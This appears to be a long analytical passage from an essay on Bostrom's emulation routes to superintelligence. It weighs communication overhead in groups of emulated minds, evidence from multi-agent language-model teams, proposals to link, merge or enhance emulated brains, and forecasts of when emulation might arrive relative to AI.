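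Bostrom himself supplies most of the objection's premises. In chapter 2, he writes that three things limit a collective's intelligence: its members' abilities, the overheads of communication, and the distortions of organisational life, such as status games. The overheads he lists include slow replies and the time and attention that communication takes.

The third premise comes from Bostrom's argument against brain-computer interfaces. Brains do not store information in a standard format. Which neurons represent a concept such as "mortgage" depends on a person's experiences, genes and luck, so there is no simple way to match one person's neurons with another's. To communicate, people have to break a thought into symbols that both sides understand, which he calls "the job of language". He thinks a device that translated one brain's activity directly into another's would probably be as hard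 to build as human-level AI, because building it would require such a deep understanding of both brains.

In chapter 3, he describes a billion copies of an AI program that merge their databases every hour, so that each copy knows everything the others have learned. He says first-generation emulations could not do this, because it requires a standard format for stored information, which they would lack.

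The third premise is weaker for copies than for strangers. Two copies that separated a minute ago have had almost exactly the same experiences, and they represent the concept "mortgage" with the same neurons. Their brains become harder to match only as they lead different lives. However, even recent copies would have to talk unless some technology could link emulations directly.

Emulated minds that communicate like humans could still form a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. He counts MegaEarth as one even though its inhabitants have only today's communication technology, so a human organisation can qualify if it is large enough. However, human-like communication could increase the number of emulations needed and restrict the problems they can solve.

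Communication would not be the main difficulty for the roughly 2,600 emulations that all the world's AI chips might run today, since many companies of that size function tolerably well. Communication overhead matters more if emulations become cheap enough to run in the millions.

### How fast people pass on information

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a 2019 study in which Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages. A syllable carried between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Speakers of languages with fewer bits per syllable talked faster, so all 17 languages conveyed about 39 bits a second.

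Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour generally conveys only about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist, for example, produces two words a second. At five letters a word, and one bit a letter because English is so predictable, that makes 10 bits a second. The estimate excludes variations that don't affect the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, striking a key slightly harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text.

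| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (world record) | 18 |
| Following a spoken presentation in English | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Typing English | 10 |

The speaking and listening figures probably differ mainly because the researchers accounted for predictability differently. Coupé's team measured how hard it is to guess the next syllable, while the listening figure uses the estimate of one bit per letter, which takes more context into account.

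Zheng and Meister think the brain itself limits how fast people communicate, rather than the mouth and fingers, which an emulation would lack. Blindfold cubers hardly move while they study the puzzle, yet they take in information only about as fast as a typist produces it. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a direct link to a computer would still communicate at around 10 bits a second. Bostrom agrees that the bottleneck is how quickly a brain can make sense of data. If they are right, giving emulations a faster data connection would achieve little unless somebody also changed the minds using it.

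Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the 10-bit figure, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). They object that the limit appears to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. This distinction would do little to help emulated researchers communicate, because researchers mostly share deliberate thoughts. If anything, it suggests that much of a surgeon's skill could never be put into words.

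A low bit rate is poor evidence of a serious bottleneck, though. "We heated the enzyme to 40 degrees and it stopped working" contains about 60 bits by the typist's measure. It takes a few seconds to say and could save a colleague a month of work. If people also learn at only about 10 bits a second, one person could in principle tell another everything she had learned today in about a day, and the useful part would usually take minutes. The time a group spends communicating depends much more on how many colleagues need to know about one another's work than on the bit rate.

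### Why overhead grows with the group

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and 2,600 make about 3.4 million. Suppose each member spends 1 percent of working time keeping up with each colleague. The labour left over for the actual work, measured in full-time people, is:

n × [1 − 0.01 × (n − 1)]

Ten people then do the work of about nine. Output peaks at around 50 people, who do the work of about 25. A hundred people spend nearly all their time talking and do the work of one.

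Real organisations avoid this by dividing into departments, with managers passing summaries up and down, so that most pairs of people never need to talk. Each summary leaves out some detail.

People in groups often achieve less per head than they do alone. In experiments published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that men in a team of eight pulled on a rope about half as hard as they did alone. Poor coordination causes part of the loss, and slacking causes the rest. In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues repeated the experiment with assistants who only pretended to pull, and the volunteers still eased off when they believed others were helping. Copies in a clan devoted to one goal might not slack, but they would still have to coordinate.

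Evidence on intellectual work points the same way. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because somebody has to train the newcomers and everybody has more people to consult. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams were more likely to introduce ideas that disrupted a field, while large teams were more likely to develop existing ones. The study can't show that team size caused this difference, since people may form large teams when the remaining work is well defined. It also provides little evidence about groups of thousands.

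### Speeding everyone up

Suppose a company of emulations spends 30 percent of its time in meetings. If its owner runs everybody a thousand times faster, meetings and other work speed up equally, so the company still spends 30 percent of its time in meetings. The company might well count as a speed superintelligence, but the extra speed doesn't make the thousandth employee any more useful than before.

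Speed also makes distance more expensive. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* calculates that light would take 2/15 of a second to go all the way round the Earth. That is also the shortest possible wait for a reply from the opposite side of the planet, and a faster mind experiences it as longer:

| Speed relative to a human | How long the wait feels |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.7 seconds |
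| 1,000 times | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 22 minutes |
| 1 million times | 37 hours |

Bostrom suggests that very fast minds who need to talk often would move into computers in the same building. In a building 100 metres long, even minds running a million times faster than humans would wait less than a subjective second for a message to cross it. Distance would therefore be a serious obstacle only to a worldwide society of very fast minds. At five or ten times human speed, which current chips might allow, it would be a minor annoyance.

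### Copying a mind that already knows the job

Copying is a much better reply, because it removes the repeated briefing that Brooks complained about. If a project takes 40 hours to explain, a thousand new people need 40,000 hours of briefing between them. A single emulation could study the project for 40 hours, and its owner could then make 999 copies that understood it equally well. The copies would also share abbreviations and half-formed hunches, so they could write shorter notes to one another than strangers could.

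Developers already do something similar with language models. In *Second Thought* (2026), a model splits into several branches that think in parallel while it waits for the result of an action. Each branch inherits everything the model has read and written so far, which removes the need for a summary or hand-off between them.

The copies start to differ as soon as they begin work. If ten of them each spend a month on a different part of the problem, the owner can make ten new copies of any one of them, but those copies will lack what the other nine learned. Copying can't combine what two minds know, so the emulations still have to use words for that.

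Combining the copies' results could take longer than briefing the copies did. If a thousand copies each write a thousand-word report, reading them all at 250 words a minute takes 67 hours. Ten readers could instead each condense a hundred reports into one of a thousand words. Each reader would need under seven hours to read their share, and the leader could read the ten summaries in 40 minutes. But the summaries would have room for only about ten words on each original report.

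How much human-like communication limits the copies depends on what they are looking for. If a thousand of them search for a flaw in a program, 999 only need to report that they failed. The successful one can explain the flaw in a paragraph, or its owner can copy that emulation.

Fresh copies also make poor checkers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, recommends copying the current conversation to continue a line of reasoning elsewhere, but warns against using the copy to check that reasoning. A commenter on the forum post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* adds that copies would waste effort duplicating research. Even if each started from a different page of search results, they would find the same references interesting and end up reading the same papers. Assigning topics in advance would reduce the overlap but require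 some more coordination.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

Some work has to happen in order. If a share s of a job can't be divided, and n workers split the rest with no overhead at all, the job gets faster by a factor of:

1 / [s + (1 − s)/n]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 1 percent of a job can't be divided, a thousand workers finish it 91 times faster than one worker would. If 10 percent can't be divided, they finish just under 10 times faster, and if half can't be, about twice as fast. A single emulation running a thousand times faster would finish all three jobs a thousand times faster, without having to coordinate with anyone.

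If an owner could freely trade the number of emulations for speed, one fast mind would usually be the better choice for any problem that one mind can handle. But on present hardware, once an emulation runs at five or ten times human speed, its owner can use additional chips only to run more emulations.

A single mind also has to learn every speciality itself. A project that draws on a hundred professions, each with five years of training, would require 500 subjective years of study before the work began, and nobody knows whether a human memory could hold it all. A team of a hundred trained specialists could start immediately, though each would know less about the others' fields.

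The objection would describe how emulations start out, but it might become less accurate the longer they worked on organising themselves better. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds limits on parallel work to a standard model of how AI research might accelerate itself. In the expanded model, the outcome depends partly on how fast new technology raises the limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. Emulations could likewise raise this limit by inventing better ways to organise themselves.

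### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Teams of language-model agents come closest to testing the objection in practice. They often consist of copies of one model, and they share work mainly through text.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. The task divides naturally because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it, whereas a team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent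 could already see. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 percent.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax" that arises when agents have to compress what they know into messages. But the study gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less time to think. The results therefore show when an owner should divide a fixed amount of effort. An owner with spare hardware for a hundred more emulations could add them without giving each one less time to think. The study also used models from 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

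Other experiments measure how much is lost in the messages. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents explored unfamiliar worlds and left a note for a successor, who carried on from the note alone. After eight generations, the successors had got about as far as an agent with continuous memory did after four. The notes failed to pass on between 19 and 48 percent of what a model could gain from experience. Stronger models still lost information, and telling the writers what to include didn't help. The loss was greatest in worlds that a model could only just learn. A pattern that takes several lifetimes to notice is lost if no note-writer has seen enough of it.

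This is a risk for schemes that rely on short-lived copies, such as Hanson's and Shulman's. When a copy ends after filing its report, any observations that didn't yet seem worth mentioning are lost. Unlike employers of humans, however, owners of emulations could store the old copy and wake it when somebody had a question.

Some losses are more mundane. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested a system in which one agent gathers the requirements for a piece of software and another writes the code, working only from what the first agent passes on. In 29 of 292 attempts, the first agent had a detail that the program needed but never passed it on. The count excludes details it passed on too late, so the problem may be more common. On compliance-review tasks, where most of these failures occurred, the affected programs scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. A copy of the first agent would already have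 had the detail, so copying a briefed mind would prevent this failure.

Summaries can also be good enough. *RobotUse* (2026) describes a robot controller whose main agent delegates visual work to helpers and gets short written reports back. It succeeded in 45.0 percent of 120 trials, against 40.8 percent for a single agent that did everything in one long conversation. The difference is five trials, which could easily be chance. The difference in text processed is more convincing, since the single agent processed almost five times as much. Here the main agent needed only the helpers' findings, without the details of how they reached them.

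Talking can even remove some of the benefit of having a group. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked up to 30 copies of a model the same question, then let them read one another's answers and revise their own. They calculated how many independent minds would have produced the same variety of answers. For 30 debating copies, that number was about 1.2 on difficult multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. It was about 6 when the copies reconsidered their maths answers without seeing anyone else's. Accuracy improved after a debate, but mostly because each copy had reconsidered its answer. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on the number of effectively independent minds.

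These models were small, and on the multiple-choice questions the copies agreed almost completely before they debated, so debate could remove little variety. People might be more stubborn than these models. The experiment still suggests that a clan of emulations should often work separately and compare answers only at the end.

The best size for a team is harder to determine. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. The average amount of text each agent processed was lowest in teams of about eight and rose with each agent added beyond that. But this measure leaves out how good the applications were, and an agent may process less text because it has less to do. The result is therefore weak evidence that eight is the best team size for any other purpose.

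Agents differ from emulations in ways that affect all these results. A language model can read a thousand pages in the time a person takes to read one, so emulations would spend far more time on every report. But an emulated expert would remember years of shared work, which these agents could not, and so might need to write down much less.

### Which problems the objection covers

| Kind of problem | Example | What more copies add |
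|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts with an easy test of success | Looking for security flaws in software | Nearly as much as their numbers suggest |
| Parts that fit together in agreed ways | Designing an aircraft | A great deal, less a growing overhead |
| A long chain in which each step needs the one before | Working through a very long calculation | Almost nothing; a faster mind would help |
| Parts that one mind has to grasp together | A new physical theory | Little, except as further attempts at the whole |

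The objection hardly applies to problems of the first kind, and for the second it is an argument about cost. Humans already design aircraft in organisations of thousands, and emulations who could copy a briefed colleague should be able to do it more cheaply. Problems of the third kind limit any group, even one whose minds are perfectly linked, because each step must finish before the next can begin.

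Communication is the main obstacle for the fourth kind. Bostrom notes that human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time. A thousand emulations can divide a large body of evidence among them, but each still has the same limit, and adding more emulations doesn't help any one of them see the whole problem. If the solution depends on noticing a relation between twenty things at once, they may never find it by writing more reports.

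Some problems of this kind are hard to solve but easy to explain once solved. Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the final equations of general relativity, which fit on one line. A thousand emulated physicists could each work on the whole problem separately, and once one of them solved it, the rest could learn the answer within weeks. Working in parallel would help only if they tried different approaches, and copies of one physicist would probably all begin with the same approach.

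## Linking, merging and altering emulated minds

Emulations would start out talking to one another as people do. But because engineers could access every neuron in an emulated brain, they could try to connect two brains directly, combine what two copies had learned, or redesign the brain itself. Any of these might help with the problems that groups handle worst, which require one mind to grasp many related things at once.

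### Joining two brains

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe how two or more minds might merge into one. Their example is an economist and a physicist whose fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both could notice. In conversation, the physicist would have to explain the right phenomenon, and neither would know which one to discuss. In a joined mind, the physicist's knowledge could occur to the economist unprompted, as the economist's own memories do.

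Sotala and Valpola model the link between brains on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million axons that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and the hemispheres then stop sharing much of what they perceive. In one test, a patient saw the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He said he had seen only "dog", but his left hand drew a fire, and he never combined the words into "hot dog". Sotala and Valpola reason that connecting two brains would do the reverse and produce a single mind. They guess this would take a similar number of fibres, "probably at least millions".

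A recent case suggests that a small part of the callosum can be enough to keep the hemispheres working together. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose surgeons had left only about a centimetre at the back. The researchers expected his hemispheres to share visual information and little else, but he passed every test. When they touched a spot on one of his hands, he located the matching spot on the other in 10 out of 10 trials. Three patients with a completely cut callosum did so in 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3. If the fibres were spread evenly along a callosum about seven centimetres long, his remaining centimetre would contain roughly 30 million, which is still in the range Sotala and Valpola suggested.

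But the case is a poor guide to joining the minds of strangers. The man was 22 when he had the operation, so his hemispheres had spent two decades learning to work together, and they had about six more years to reorganise before the tests. Some patients with similar remnants did have trouble when they took such tests within months of surgery.

Sotala and Valpola consider three ways to link minds. Surgeons could connect living brains directly, or connect each brain to an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would gradually become part of the mind and could then link to other people's. The third way is to upload the brains first. Adding a connection between neurons in two emulations might then be no different from adding one within a single brain. They call this wiring a "computer science problem", but each area of the cortex also has to learn what the signals from other areas mean, so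 a new link would carry noise until both sides had learned to use it. They expect this learning to take at least days for an exocortex, and more likely months or years.

Running linked emulations faster would shorten the time they need to learn to understand each other, but without working plasticity they could not learn this at all. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple writes that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

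Joining brains might also add less intelligence than one would expect. Cutting the corpus callosum usually changes scores on ordinary intelligence tests little, so reconnecting the hemispheres presumably wouldn't raise them much. Two experts have more to offer each other than two hemispheres with the same experiences, but they might still have to share one focus of attention. In 1989, Steven Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients searched a display faster when its items were spread across both sides of their vision. People with an intact callosum gained nothing from this, apparently because the connection merges the hemispheres' two searches into one.

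Sotala and Valpola accept that a direct link would probably leave a single stream of conscious thought. They suggest that an exocortex could keep several streams separate while they shared the same memories. Such a mind would come much closer to considering twenty things at once, but no brain works this way, so builders would have to invent the design.

### Translating between different brains

Research on brain scans suggests that Bostrom may be too pessimistic about translating one brain's activity directly into another's, at least for perception.

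Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, argue that different people's brains hold much the same information in different fine-scale patterns. Suppose two people watch the same film in a scanner. Each person's data form a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each location in the cortex. Hyperalignment looks for a matrix R that turns one table, A, into something close to the other, B:

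A × R ≈ B

R mixes the columns, so one location in the second brain corresponds to a blend of many locations in the first. In the usual version, R can only rotate or reflect the data, which preserves the distances between patterns. If the pattern for a dog is closer to the pattern for a wolf than to the one for a chair, it stays closer after translation. The method therefore works only to the extent that the two people's patterns are similarly related to one another. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* aligns people without using a shared film. It describes each of 59,412 points on the cortex by how closely its activity follows that of 360 brain regions, then uses those descriptions for the alignment.

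Wang, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, converted activity from one person's visual cortex into another's, even when the two had looked at different pictures. They used an image-recognition network as a common reference for what each picture contained. Across 20 pairings of five people, the converted patterns had a correlation of 0.62 with the real ones after correction for noise, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.56 when the two people's training pictures didn't overlap. A decoder trained on the second person could turn the first person's converted activity into recognisable images, though it identified them less accurately than from the second person's own activity.

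These scans can't distinguish single neurons, and the visual cortex has a similar layout in everybody. A concept like "mortgage" is much harder, because scientists have no equally good reference for what a person means by it. Emulations would remove some practical limits, since researchers could record every neuron without noise while two emulations watched the same films and read the same books for years.

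Even with more data, a map between two brains would cover only what both already know. If the physicist has a concept that the economist lacks, the economist's brain has no matching pattern to activate. The economist would have to build the concept from ideas he already had, just as he would if somebody explained it to him. A link could convey images and hunches that are hard to put into words, and it might make the explanation much faster, but he would still have to learn some physics.

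### Copies start out aligned

Two copies of one emulation start with matching neurons, so engineers could link each neuron to its counterpart without translating the signals between them. The neurons would match less closely as the copies learned different things.

Nobody knows how quickly copies of an emulated mind would diverge, since nobody has copied a brain. Most synapses on dendritic spines last for months, which suggests that much of the match between copies would survive for a while. But in 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues found that neurons in the mouse parietal cortex changed their roles in a familiar maze task over several weeks, although the mice performed it just as well. Copies might therefore diverge even while doing the same routine work. Engineers could, however, log every change and update the map between the copies as they went, which is far easier than matching two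 unrelated minds from scratch.

Copies also avoid some of the social barriers that Sotala and Valpola list. A mind that opens its memories to another has to trust that the other is honest, and an enemy might build a flawed mind to join and damage a group. Two people who think they share a goal might discover on merging that they meant different things by it. A recent copy is a much safer partner because it differs little from the original, but for the same reason it has less to contribute.

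### Merging what copies have learned

Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds with brain-like memory could pool their knowledge by combining the synaptic changes that each had made. For a synapse with strength W₀ when two copies separated, and strengths W₁ and W₂ after each had learned something, the simplest rule is:

merged strength = W₀ + (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀)

Merging this way works well if the copies have changed different synapses. But if a synapse started at 1.0 and one copy has raised it to 1.4 while the other has lowered it to 0.6, the merged strength is 1.0 and both changes are lost.

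Copies might collide in this way more often than chance would suggest. Experiments by Sheena Josselyn and her colleagues show that a mouse tends to store a new memory in whichever suitable neurons are most excitable at the time. Two fresh copies have the same excitable neurons, so they would tend to store different experiences in the same cells. Memories that share cells can become linked, so when the merged emulation tried to recall one copy's experience, it might also remember the other's.

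Some of what the copies learned might not be stored in the synapses. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* points out that when *C. elegans* learns a new temperature preference, part of the change is in signalling proteins inside a neuron. Builders would need to know every place where a brain stores what it learns before they could be sure of merging all of it.

One copy could also teach the other by replaying its experiences over a neural link. The hippocampus seems to do something similar during sleep, when it replays recent events to the cortex. Replay would be slower than adding numbers, but the receiving brain would fit each memory among its own, so builders would need to understand much less about where memories are stored.

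### What artificial networks can do

Merging can work in artificial neural networks, and a common origin matters a great deal. In 2016, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network different examples. Averaging a pair's weights (the strengths of a network's connections) produced a network better than either if both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than both if they had started from different ones. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues merged separately trained copies of larger models by adding up their changes, as in the formula above. The merged model could do both copies' tasks nearly as well as each copy did its own.

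This is encouraging for copies of an emulation, but those tests mostly measured broad skills such as classifying images. A skill can survive small errors in many weights, whereas the memory of one conversation may not. Developers also train these networks by methods that no brain is known to use.

Language models can also share their working state without merging. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each word in a KV cache, which it uses to choose the next word. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model pass this cache to each other instead of writing messages. These teams were up to 14.6 percent more accurate than the alternatives tested and finished about four times faster than teams that used text.

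The copies may have improved without sharing thoughts. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiving copy the cache from a different question. On ordinary benchmarks, the wrong cache worked about as well as the right one. On a set of medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it for the wrong one lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The receiver benefited from having some well-formed cache but made little use of its contents.

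The link carried information when the receiver could not answer reliably without it. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender made-up facts that couldn't be guessed, then asked questions with four possible answers. One model answered all 1,500 questions correctly with a cache that contained the relevant facts, and did no better than chance with one that lacked them. But a released system that uses a trained translator to connect two different models showed no sign of passing on the facts.

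Other work also finds that copies are easier to link than different systems. *Agent Primitives* (2026) limits its experiments to agents running the same model so that their internal states will match. Linking different systems usually takes extra training. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), for example, trains a small network to translate a non-language agent's internal state into a form that a language model can read. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and aligns the internal states of different models with a rotation much like the one in hyperalignment. It also cites a controlled study in which sharing internal states worked as well as sharing text but never better.

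Copies of a language model can share working state more easily than brains can. A model already has a mechanism for reading its cache, so engineers can attach another copy's cache and the model can use it immediately. A brain's working state is spread over neurons that its own thinking already uses, and imposing a second brain's activity on them would disrupt both brains.

### Altering an emulation

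In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines may scan their brains, load them into a computer and then enhance the result. Bostrom suggests that researchers could try adding neurons to an area of the cortex, or making the neurons there more or less excitable.

In chapter 4 of his book, he describes how fast such work might go with a rough equation:

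rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be very high until the first human emulation exists, because making one takes enormous scanning projects. He expects it to drop sharply after that, since improving a working emulation is mostly a software problem, and to rise again once programmers have found the easy gains.

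Most of the easy gains Bostrom lists would not make an individual emulation cleverer. Better code and simpler neuron models would make it cheaper to run or faster, scanning more people would add new talents to the workforce, and better management would help emulations work together. Only the experiments on the brain itself are meant to improve the mind. He also warns that emulations would inherit some of the limits of human memory, so a fast one might need changes to its architecture before it could keep learning indefinitely.

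Crude changes to a brain sometimes help. In 1999, Joe Tsien's group gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in plasticity, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. Sotala and Valpola cite another experiment, in which mice born with a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment gained a new dimension of colour vision. The cortex learned to use the new signal by itself, without anyone redesigning the visual system. An emulated brain might likewise find a use for added neurons that its builders didn't know how to wire.

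The same research gives a reason for caution, because other scientists later found that Tsien's mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain. In people, making neurons more excitable can cause seizures. The LessWrong memo on emulation argues that making a person much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention than the small chemical changes that already alter personality, and that its effects would be very hard to interpret.

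Researchers working on emulations could at least undo a failed change and try another. A workforce of emulations that accept deletion, as Shulman describes, could test thousands of variants, although some of those variants might suffer. Judging the results would be difficult because a memory test takes minutes, but a change in values or mental stability might take years to appear. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, observing one variant costs about $1.3 million for a subjective week and $70 million for a subjective year. Researchers would therefore be tempted to select for traits that short tests can measure.

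### How far towards quality superintelligence?

An altered emulation would count as a quality superintelligence only if it surpassed humans by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. Possible alterations differ greatly in how close they might bring an emulation to that level and in how much builders would have to understand before making them.

| Change | What builders would have to understand | What it might add |
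|---|---|---|
| Linking recent copies | How to keep two active brains stable together | Faster sharing, perhaps at the cost of separate attention |
| Linking different people | How their patterns correspond, and how brains learn new signals | Insights that need two kinds of expertise |
| Merging copies' memories | Everywhere that a brain stores what it learns | Less time spent on reports and briefings |
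| Adjusting excitability or plasticity | Little at first, but a great deal to predict side effects | Better memory or concentration |
| Adding neurons | How new cells find useful connections | Unknown, possibly large |
| Adding new mental abilities | How circuits produce thought | Quality superintelligence, if it works |

The first three changes mainly make communication easier. They could make a collective of emulations much more effective, and a tightly linked group might eventually think as one mind. But nothing known about brains shows that such a mind would be qualitatively smarter than its members.

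Adding neurons has a better precedent. According to Bostrom, human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and the gap in ability is enormous. But human brains are only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so size isn't enough. He thinks specialised circuits matter too, and points to people who are otherwise normal but can't recognise a simple tune. There may be equally useful abilities that every human lacks. To add one deliberately, builders would need a theory of how thinking works, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Bostrom counts such fundamental changes to the architecture as AI rather than emulation.

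Builders could try to imitate evolution, which produced human intelligence without any theory, by making many variants and keeping the best. However, evolution took millions of years, and every variant had time to grow up. If an enlarged brain needed a twenty-year childhood to organise its new neurons, raising one candidate at five times human speed would take four years and cost about $1.4 billion at the same hourly price.

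## Whether emulation would come before other machine superintelligence

Emulation is a route to superintelligence only if somebody emulates a human before ordinary AI becomes superintelligent. Published dates for the first human emulation range from before 2040 to the next century, partly because forecasters used different methods and had different kinds of emulation in mind.

### When could somebody emulate a human?

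In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated only when the hardware would become affordable, for example between 2033 and 2068 for a level 5 model with ion channels. Emulation also requires a scan and working neuron models, so these dates are weak evidence of when the whole project would succeed.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other parts. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg drew these:

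- The level of detail needed, centred on level 5 and usually within about a level of it.
- The budget for computing, from $1 million to $1 billion.
- The future price of computing, from past data fitted with a curve that eventually levels off.
- The year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at any time in the 30 years after 2014.
- The time from then until scanning works, about ten years with a standard deviation of ten.
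- The time from then until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In one model, emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Across 100,000 runs, the median arrival date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent came before 2040. These figures exclude the 20 percent of runs in which hardware never became good enough, and they are conditional on emulation being possible.

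Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. But when Sandberg used a different set of computing prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent and hardware in 32 percent. The median date hardly changed, moving to 2059, so the model's date is fairly stable, but the main obstacle depends on which prices are used.

Two developments since 2014 make neuroscience more likely to be ready last. The roadmap's figure for level 5 is about 700 times the processing that Zanichelli and colleagues calculate for their detailed model, which also tracks ion channels. Hardware may therefore be ready sooner than Sandberg assumed. Arguably, nobody has yet begun the industrial effort to scan whole human brains. If so, the average starting date in Sandberg's model moves from 2029 to about 2035, which delays both scanning and neuroscience.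 Sandberg says his model's results mostly combine his own guesses.

Schons bases his estimate on costs, technical trends and conversations with experts. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls this optimistic and says the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the 2090s. His budget for the human emulation also looks too low, because elsewhere in the essay he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

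| Forecast | Method | Date for a human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Hardware prices | Level 5 hardware for $1 million between 2033 and 2068 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random draws from guessed inputs | Median of 2064, if it ever arrives |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | A technical plan with unlimited funding | Possibly before 2040 |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | Survey | 50 percent chance by 2125 |
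| Schons, 2026 | Costs, trends and expert opinion | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The survey asked about an indistinguishable copy, but Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Generic emulations could be enough for superintelligence, so his earlier, more optimistic date is more relevant here.

### How far ahead is AI?

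*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) compares forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, whereas a survey a year earlier had given 2060. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

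AI has since taken on more of the work that emulations were expected to do. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Open-ended research is still harder for AI. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

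Progress from AGI to superintelligence could be slow. But even on Schons's date, emulation would come first only if AI fell short of superintelligence for another two decades. That could happen if AI research stalled or governments stopped it, but neither looks like the default.

### Partial copies of the brain

Bostrom expected AI to reach superintelligence before emulation did, even if brain research went well. Emulation researchers would collect extensive anatomical data and build better models of cortical circuits, and AI developers could use both long before anyone had a complete copy of a brain. The result would be neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from the brain without copying any particular brain. A developer who learned how the cortex holds items in working memory could build that into an AI system without knowing how the brain controls sleep or moves a hand.

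He calls this a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to produce another. His examples include artificial neurons, which came from neuroanatomy, and reinforcement learning, which came from behaviourist psychology.

Neuroscience has contributed less to AI more recently. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists 20 major innovations in machine learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network used for images. Both date from before 1990. It estimates that neuroscience now speeds up AI by about 3 percent, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by roughly a day.

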